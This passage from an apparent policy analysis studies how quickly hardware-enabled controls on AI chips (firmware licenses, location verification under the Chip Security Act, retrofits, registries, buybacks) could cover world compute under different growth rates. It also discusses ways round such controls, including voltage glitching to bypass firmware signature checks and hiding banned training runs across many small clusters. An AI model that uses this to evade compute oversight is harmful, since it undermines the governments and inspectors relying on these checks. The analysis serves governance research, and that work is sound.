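| 1x (flat) | 74% | 67% |

The four-year figure is still about right under a moderate slowdown. It looks too optimistic if shipments stay flat, because a quarter to a third of compute would still lack the control. The last column may be more realistic for hardware that takes several years to develop. If engineers started at the end of 2026 and took four years, the first chips with the control would ship at the end of 2030, when growth will probably have slowed already.

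Petrie and Aarne (2025) made a later estimate with an explicit turnover assumption in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Using Epoch AI's data on Nvidia's chip generations, which covered a period of 2.3x yearly growth, they estimated that an old generation stops being useful for developing the most advanced AI 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one launches. Adding the control to all leading chip designs would take another 1 to 4 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years.

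Petrie and Aarne noted that slower growth would lengthen this delay. By the steady-growth formula, old chips take about twice as long to fall to a given share at 1.5x growth as at 2.3x, so 2.7 to 3.9 years would become about 5.5 to 8 years (own calculation, ignoring chip retirement). The true delay would probably be shorter, because developers also abandon old chips for better ones, and chips could keep improving even if companies bought fewer of them.

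Controls that can withstand attacks by a government may take longer to develop. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* forecasts that this kind of hardware would take 3 to 7 years to develop, and that replacing the chips at major data centers would take another 3 to 5. It puts the earliest feasible date for wide deployment between about 2032 and 2037, counting from early 2026.

### US proposals for location checks

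The United States may require a simpler kind of control much sooner. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, aims to stop smuggling by verifying where exported AI chips are. In mid-November 2026, lawmakers were considering it and two other chip-security bills for the Senate's version of the annual defense bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Congress almost always passes the defense bill, and Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, expected its final text in December.

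The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The department could choose from methods including inspections, company statements and location signals from the chips. Rehman, who has no legal background, objected that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections when surprise visits would be harder to evade.

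To signal its location, a chip exchanges coded messages with servers at known places. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, and that the H100 already has the secure hardware this method would need.

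The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Nvidia is a member, but Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

The House committee's version covers only chips that companies export or transfer abroad, so it would not reach 90% of world compute at any growth rate. If the United States keeps its 72% share, the rule could eventually cover at most about 28%. That may be enough for a law against smuggling, but it falls far short of controlling all new chips.

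However, the bill might reach some older chips, because it also applies when a company re-exports a chip or transfers it within a foreign country. A used H100 might therefore need a location check when its owner sells it.

### The cost of waiting

Each year of delay in starting a built-in control adds a year's shipments to the compute it doesn't cover. The next table compares a control that starts on time with one that starts a year late, assuming steady growth and six-year chip lives (own calculation). Both shares are for four years after the original start date.

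| Yearly growth | Uncontrolled stock if on time | Uncontrolled stock if a year late | Uncontrolled share if on time | Uncontrolled share if a year late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 100 | 250 | 2% | 6% |
| 1.5x | 100 | 150 | 12% | 23% |
| 1.25x | 100 | 125 | 20% | 34% |

At 2.5x annual growth, a year's delay adds 150 units of uncontrolled compute, six times as much as at 1.25x. But it raises the later uncontrolled share by only 4 percentage points, compared with 14 at 1.25x, because many more new chips arrive afterward. The chips shipped during the delay would start at 60% of the stock and fall below 10% in about two years. At 1.25x, they would start at about 27% and take about four and a half years to do so.

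As in the scenarios for 2030, the worst case is a delay while growth is fast, followed by a slowdown. If Congress passed the Chip Security Act in December 2026 and the Commerce Department took the full year it is allowed, the rule would not cover 2027 exports, which could be more than double those of 2026.

Petrie and Aarne wanted their hardware ready by 2027 because companies planned enormous data centers for 2025 to 2030, and AI development after 2030 might still run on the same equipment. Slower growth makes it more likely that this equipment will still be in use then.

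A delay in setting rules does less harm if new chips already have the security features needed to enforce them. Aarne, Fist and Withers pointed out that nobody has to use these features right away. A government that takes three years to decide what to require can still apply its rules to the chips that shipped in the meantime. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, similarly argue that research can't wait until policymakers need these tools, because changing chips takes so long.

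Waiting can also help, because a later control may be harder to defeat. CNAS proposed adding controls in stages, which avoids having to choose between acting now and waiting. Companies would first use firmware to put simple licenses on exported chips, then make new chips show visible evidence of tampering, and finally make tampering extremely difficult.

### Measures that reach installed chips

A government can also shorten the wait by applying controls to chips already in use. If it reaches a fraction r of the installed stock on the day the new-chip rule begins, then coverage reaches 90% after:

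t = ln(10 × (1 − r)) / ln(G)

The table gives the results, leaving out retirement (own calculation).

| Share of installed compute reached | Years to 90% at 2.5x | At 1.5x | At 1.25x |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 5.7 | 10.3 |
| Half | 1.8 | 4.0 | 7.2 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 1.7 | 3.1 |

A measure that reaches half of the installed chips saves one doubling time of the stock. That is nine months if the stock grows 2.5x a year and more than three years if it grows 1.25x a year, so such measures save much more time when growth is slow.

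Firmware updates are the fastest option. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes firmware that lets a chip run only with a regularly renewed license, so a stolen or smuggled chip would soon stop working. The paper roughly estimates that a proof of concept would take three months to develop and a sturdier version six months.

The chip's designer has to help with a firmware update, because many chips run only firmware that carries the manufacturer's digital signature. Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker with physical access may get around this by disrupting the chip's voltage as it checks the signature. An owner may also simply refuse the update. Firmware updates therefore suit large American cloud companies better than companies in a country already under a ban, which have strong reason to refuse them.

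A retrofit adds a separate device to an existing server. The device might replace the part that connects the server to the network, and a sealed case could protect it from tampering. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that retrofits would take 1 to 3 years to prepare, compared with 2 to 5 years for new chips with stronger security.

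The time estimate for controls built into new chips includes the time those chips take to spread through the stock, so slower growth would lengthen it. A retrofit program adds devices to existing chips, so it doesn't have to wait for them to become a small share of the stock. But an attacker may find it easier to detach an added device than to disable one inside the chip.

**Registration** gives each chip an identity and records its owner and location. Ansari thinks governments could set up a registry in the near term. Inspectors could use it to find chips later and to notice missing ones more easily, but it can't stop anyone from misusing a chip.

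Registration works best soon after chips are bought. A company that bought 50,000 chips in 2025 probably still knows where they are, but they may be much harder to trace in 2030 if the company has resold them through several dealers.

**Consolidation** moves chips into a small number of monitored data centers, where inspectors can count them and install cameras. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), most of the world's AI compute is already in relatively few large data centers, so the main task is to bring in the smaller holdings. Scher and Thiergart suggest tax incentives for universities and startups that move their chips to large sites. Barnett would limit direct sales to small buyers and offer them remote access instead.

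A slowdown could make consolidation harder. Large companies may sell older chips to many smaller buyers, and those chips would make up a larger share of the world's compute than they do during a boom.

A **buyback** would remove old chips altogether, and its cost would depend heavily on rents. At the October 2026 rent of $2.73 an hour, the owner of a fully rented H100 earns about $22,700 a year after paying for electricity. Compensating owners for one year of lost earnings on the 4.6 million H100-equivalents of Hopper chips sold by late October 2025 would cost about $104 billion. If rents fell to 72 cents an hour, as in the earlier example of a slump, it would cost about $23 billion (own calculation, leaving out upkeep).

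Buying back old chips is therefore cheapest when weak demand has slowed growth, which is also when they make up an unusually large share of the stock. It would be very expensive during a shortage, when customers still need them. A voluntary program would also miss the owners who most wanted to avoid controls.

### Should controls cover only new chips?

Gomes argues that controls can succeed by governing new compute as it enters use. Older chips would run without controls for years, but their share of compute would shrink as new chips spread. Gomes compares this to the phaseouts of leaded gasoline and ozone-depleting chemicals. Governments gave those transitions several years but required new production to meet stricter standards.

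This argument is strong while compute grows quickly. If the stock grew 2.5x a year for four years, only about 2% of it would lack controls, and governments would not have to find and modify millions of old chips. The argument is weaker under slow growth, because much of the decline in the share without controls then has to come from retirement, and an AI chip may run for six years or more, unlike gasoline, which burns soon after someone buys it.

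Barnett replies that governments should find and track existing chips now. It is much easier to follow new chips from a few factories than to locate old ones once companies have sold them around the world, and that spread may be impossible to reverse. Barnett also worries that even a small share of existing chips could be a dangerous amount. Scher and Thiergart also list tracking existing chips among the measures governments need to start early.

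Gomes supports tracking chip ownership and inspecting chips where necessary, and Barnett wants location checks built into the next generation of chips. They disagree mainly about how urgently governments need to deal with older ones.

Because growth may slow, governments have reason to start tracking old chips now. If growth continues at 2.5x, they will have put some effort into tracking chips that soon make up a tiny share of the total. If growth slows and they have no records, they may have to search for chips that still supply a tenth or more of the world's compute. Retrofitting or buying back every old chip is harder to justify now, because it costs far more than tracking and may be unnecessary if growth stays fast.

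## Does the share of old chips matter, or the amount?

In the scenarios for 2030, pre-control chips that last six years provide from 2% to 41% of the world's compute. Their total computing power is about 45 million H100-equivalents in every scenario (own calculation), so their share varies only because the number of newer chips does. A government that wants to keep a rival behind should care mostly about the old chips' share, while one that wants to stop anyone from training a particularly dangerous model should care more about their total computing power.

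### A fixed cluster and a moving frontier

If the best models keep needing more compute, as they have so far, old chips matter less as their share shrinks. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020. OpenAI's total computing power has recently grown about 4x a year.

Suppose a cluster (a group of chips linked to work on one job) is as large as any in the world today but never gets another chip. By the steady-growth formula, after t years it will have 1/G^t of the largest clusters' computing power, where G now stands for those clusters' yearly growth factor (own calculation).

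| Yearly growth of the largest clusters | Old cluster's relative size after one year | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/256 |
| 2.5x | 40% | 16% | 3% |
| 1.4x | 71% | 51% | 26% |

The lowest rate is roughly what a constant budget would buy. Epoch AI found that chips sold at the end of 2025 delivered about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as those sold in early 2023, an improvement of about 1.4x a year.

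After four years of 4x annual growth, the old cluster would need 70 years to do what a leading cluster does in 100 days. With 1.4x annual growth, it would need about a year, so a patient owner could still train a competitive model.

Leading labs have been taking a larger share of the world's compute, so old chips shrink faster relative to those labs than they do relative to the world total. If a leading lab's compute grows 4x a year and the world's grows 2.5x, a fixed cluster's share of world compute falls to 16% of its starting level in two years, while its size relative to the lab falls to 6% of its starting level.

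### When a small share is enough

Barnett has in mind an international agreement that bans training runs above a certain amount of compute and moves all but the smallest clusters into monitored data centers. If leading labs stopped training larger models, an old cluster would no longer fall behind. A hidden group of chips large enough for one banned training run could then defeat the agreement, even if inspectors monitored every other chip.

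The largest training run Epoch AI had identified by mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. At 40% of that speed, a run of this size would take about 145,000 H100s 100 days. That many chips would be 0.3% of the pre-control compute still running in the 2030 scenarios. If inspectors found 99% of that compute, the remaining 1% would be enough for three such runs (own calculation).

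A model dangerous enough to ban might need much more compute than Grok 4 did. If it needed 100 times as much, training it would take 14.5 million H100s running for 100 days. That is about a third of the old stock, and so many chips would be very hard to hide. Barnett points out that nobody knows how much untracked hardware would be too much, and that nobody can predict a model's abilities before it is trained. This uncertainty makes the argument hard to test, and it is why Barnett recommends that governments act early.

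Hiding a large run may also become easier, because developers are learning to train one model across many separate clusters, each of which could be too small for the agreement to cover.

Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Barnett puts training at 10,000 or 100,000 chips and running at only a few. The largest open-weight models are about 1 terabyte each, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two ordinary eight-chip servers could hold one (own calculation). If a dangerous model leaked, even a tiny fraction of the old chips could run it.

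### What better algorithms do for a fixed cluster

The compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls every year as researchers find better ways to train models. Barnett cites estimates of this reduction ranging from 3x to 60x a year. The table shows how the 145,000 H100s needed for a run like Grok 4's would shrink at these rates, with 10x as an illustrative middle case (own calculation).

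| Yearly reduction in compute needed | H100s needed after one year | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 48,000 | 16,000 | 1,800 |
| 10x | 14,500 | 1,450 | 15 |
| 60x | 2,400 | 40 | Less than 1 |

If training became 60x more efficient each year, by the fourth year a single H100 could train a model to match Grok 4 in about a day, which is a good reason to doubt that such a rate could last that long. But even at 3x a year, a small data center could do the work of a giant one within four years. Under Barnett's agreement, governments would have to keep lowering the compute limit and looking for smaller clusters, so it would also restrict research into more efficient training.

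Small clusters may gain less from new algorithms than the largest ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a network for each token, might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations but four times as efficient in a run of 10^25. If many algorithms work this way, the smallest numbers in the table are too low.

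Better algorithms also help the leading labs, so they don't change an old cluster's relative size. They do reduce how many years it is behind. If algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of A each year, the fixed cluster's useful compute grows by A and the frontier's by G × A. After t years, the cluster can train the kind of model the frontier could train this many years earlier:

lag = t × ln(G) / (ln(G) + ln(A))

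The next table gives the lag after four years (own calculation).

| Yearly growth of the largest clusters | Lag if algorithms improve 3x a year | Lag if they improve 60x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4x | 2.2 years | 1.0 year |
| 2.5x | 1.8 years | 0.7 years |
| 1.4x | 0.9 years | 0.3 years |

These lags assume that the cluster's owner learns about new algorithms as soon as the leading labs do. Open-weight models provide a rough check on the lags, since many of their developers have less compute than the leading labs. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by four months since January. But open-weight developers keep adding chips, so an owner with a fixed cluster would probably fall further behind.

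### If compute slows, do algorithms slow too?

Researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so a slowdown in compute could also slow algorithmic progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models this link and measures capability by time horizon, a metric from METR, an organization that tests AI models. An AI's time horizon is how long a person takes to do software tasks that the AI completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months.

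The model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

In the first formula, Y is the time horizon, C is the compute used for training, and A is the factor by which better algorithms multiply that compute. F converts the product of A and C into a time horizon. In the second formula, dA/dt is how fast algorithms improve, and ∝ means "is proportional to". E is the compute used for experiments, λ measures how much running extra experiments helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

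If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experimental compute also grow at the same rate, then:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Here γ measures how strongly the time horizon responds to training compute. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been constant over that period. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons. For example, if compute growth slowed from 4x a year to 2x a year, a time horizon that had doubled every seven months would double every 14.

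Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant on two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in each family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute, so if γ is constant, time horizon should rise with compute in a straight line on logarithmic scales, with the same slope for both families.

A single slope fit the results well, explaining 91% of the variation within the groups of results, and 95% after adjusting for how efficiently the developers divided compute between model size and training data. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. But two families are a small sample, most of the time horizons were estimates from other benchmarks, and the line flattened somewhat for the largest models.

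Going by that slope, after four years of 4x growth a year at the frontier, a model trained on the old cluster with the latest algorithms could do tasks only about a twelfth as long as the best model could. With 1.4x growth a year, it could do tasks more than half as long (own calculation).

In this model, slower compute growth slows algorithmic progress in proportion, so after four years the old cluster would lag by about two years at either growth rate (own calculation, using the value of λ/β that Whitfill and colleagues cite for OpenAI). When the frontier advances more slowly, those two years would represent a much smaller difference in ability.

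Whitfill and colleagues forecast the effect of a slowdown using OpenAI's spending projections, reported in 2025, in which compute growth slows from about 2028.

| Milestone | Effect of the slowdown |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% reliability | 2 years later |
| One-month tasks, 50% reliability | 2033 instead of 2029 |
| One-month tasks, 80% reliability | 7 years later |

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after growth has slowed. If the flattening in the test is real, the delays would be longer, with one-week tasks arriving seven years late instead of two. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference. If OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6x a year, halving compute growth reduces time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

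These milestones describe benchmark tasks, and ordinary work is messier. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of METR-style time horizons with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's data indicated and 41 times as long as Google's data indicated.

In the model, the same slowdown that keeps old chips' share high could also make a given amount of old compute less dangerous, by slowing algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given capability by about 3.5x a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.9x to 37x. If slower compute growth halved that rate, to about 1.9x a year, matching Grok 4 after four years would take about 12,000 H100s instead of about 1,000 (own calculation).

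### Can AI speed up research without more compute?

That conclusion depends on an assumption in the main version of the model that neither human nor AI researchers can speed up progress without more compute. That assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster on a fixed number of chips. If one occurred, the chips already installed could become far more dangerous even with no new shipments.

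Capabilities have already grown faster than a fixed ratio to compute would predict. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after around April 2024 as in the two years before. A forum post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, put growth in time horizons at about 10x a year, up from about 3x before 2024. Growth in training compute didn't jump in the same way.

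Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for good results, is a likely cause. It helped produce "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that these models improved two to three times as fast as others on a combination of three measures, although a fourth showed no acceleration.

Developers could increase reinforcement learning quickly because it had used little compute before. That explains how GPT-5 could use less training compute than GPT-4.5 and still be better. Epoch AI expected this rapid growth to last not much more than a year, because reinforcement learning would soon take up a large part of the training budget. The 2024 speedup is therefore evidence against a constant γ, but only weak evidence that research doesn't need more compute.

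It also suggests the forecast's dates are too late. If time horizons grew 10x a year, AI would reach one-month tasks around the end of 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown began (own calculation).

In November 2026, OpenAI published data on pretraining loss that might point to a second speedup. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before any reinforcement learning (lower is better). Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed 13 OpenAI models for METR. On a test set taken from OpenAI's own code, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

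AI help with research could explain this, but so could a backlog of unused ideas and compute. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, noted that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. By this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, then applied ideas that people had already developed and used compute it had accumulated. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, similarly found little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. The test set was also small.

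Pretraining loss also leaves out much of recent progress. Lorica (2026) pointed out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, and Kaplan (2026) stressed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that reinforcement learning doesn't affect pretraining loss.

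The broader capability indexes did not show the same break in 2026, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR researchers hypothesized that models differ in how well they use longer answers. The indexes may also be missing something, because Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

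Anthropic's models began improving faster in late 2025, and many people attributed this to coding agents helping with research. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist disagreed in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models had sped up by a similar amount in 2024, when agents were too weak to have caused it, so Anthropic may just have scaled up reinforcement learning a year later.

None of this shows that research can speed up without more compute, but the possibility is serious enough that governments shouldn't count on a chip slowdown to slow algorithms. OpenAI's chief scientist thinks AI could help produce a burst of better training algorithms as early as 2027. If algorithms kept improving while chip shipments slowed, old chips would keep a large share of world compute, and it would take fewer of them to train a dangerous model.

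### Old chips and AI agents

Old chips' share also depends on their use, because capacity for running AI agents has been growing faster than raw compute. At Li's growth rates of 4.6x a year for agent capacity and 2.6x for raw compute, chips in place at the start of a year would make up 22% of agent capacity and 38% of raw compute at the end of it (own calculation, assuming no chips are retired).

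Older chips are at a disadvantage partly because they have less memory, which Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* counts along with raw speed. When an agent works through a very long conversation, the chip has to keep data about all the earlier text. SemiAnalysis explains that this can fill the chip's high-bandwidth memory, so the system has to move some of the data to slower memory elsewhere. The newer B200 has more than twice as much high-bandwidth memory as the H100.

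Li's two growth rates imply that a unit of newly added compute could do about 2.25 times as much agent work as an older unit. The next table applies that ratio to a control that takes effect after a period of 2.5x growth (own calculation, assuming no chips are retired).

| Yearly growth in shipments after the control | Old share of raw compute after two years | Old share of agent capacity after two years |
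|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 16% | 8% |
| 1.5x | 31% | 16% |
| 1x (flat) | 45% | 27% |

The ratio comes from one year, when Blackwell chips were replacing Hoppers as the main product. The chips installed by the end of 2026 would already include many Blackwells, so the gap could be smaller unless Rubin brings a similar improvement.

Old chips can run more agents even as their share of agent capacity falls. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by 9x to 900x a year, depending on the level. Chips improve much more slowly, so much of the decline must come from better models and software, which can also run on old chips. If those accounted for only 3x a year, the same chips could run nine times as many copies of an equally capable model after two years (own calculation).
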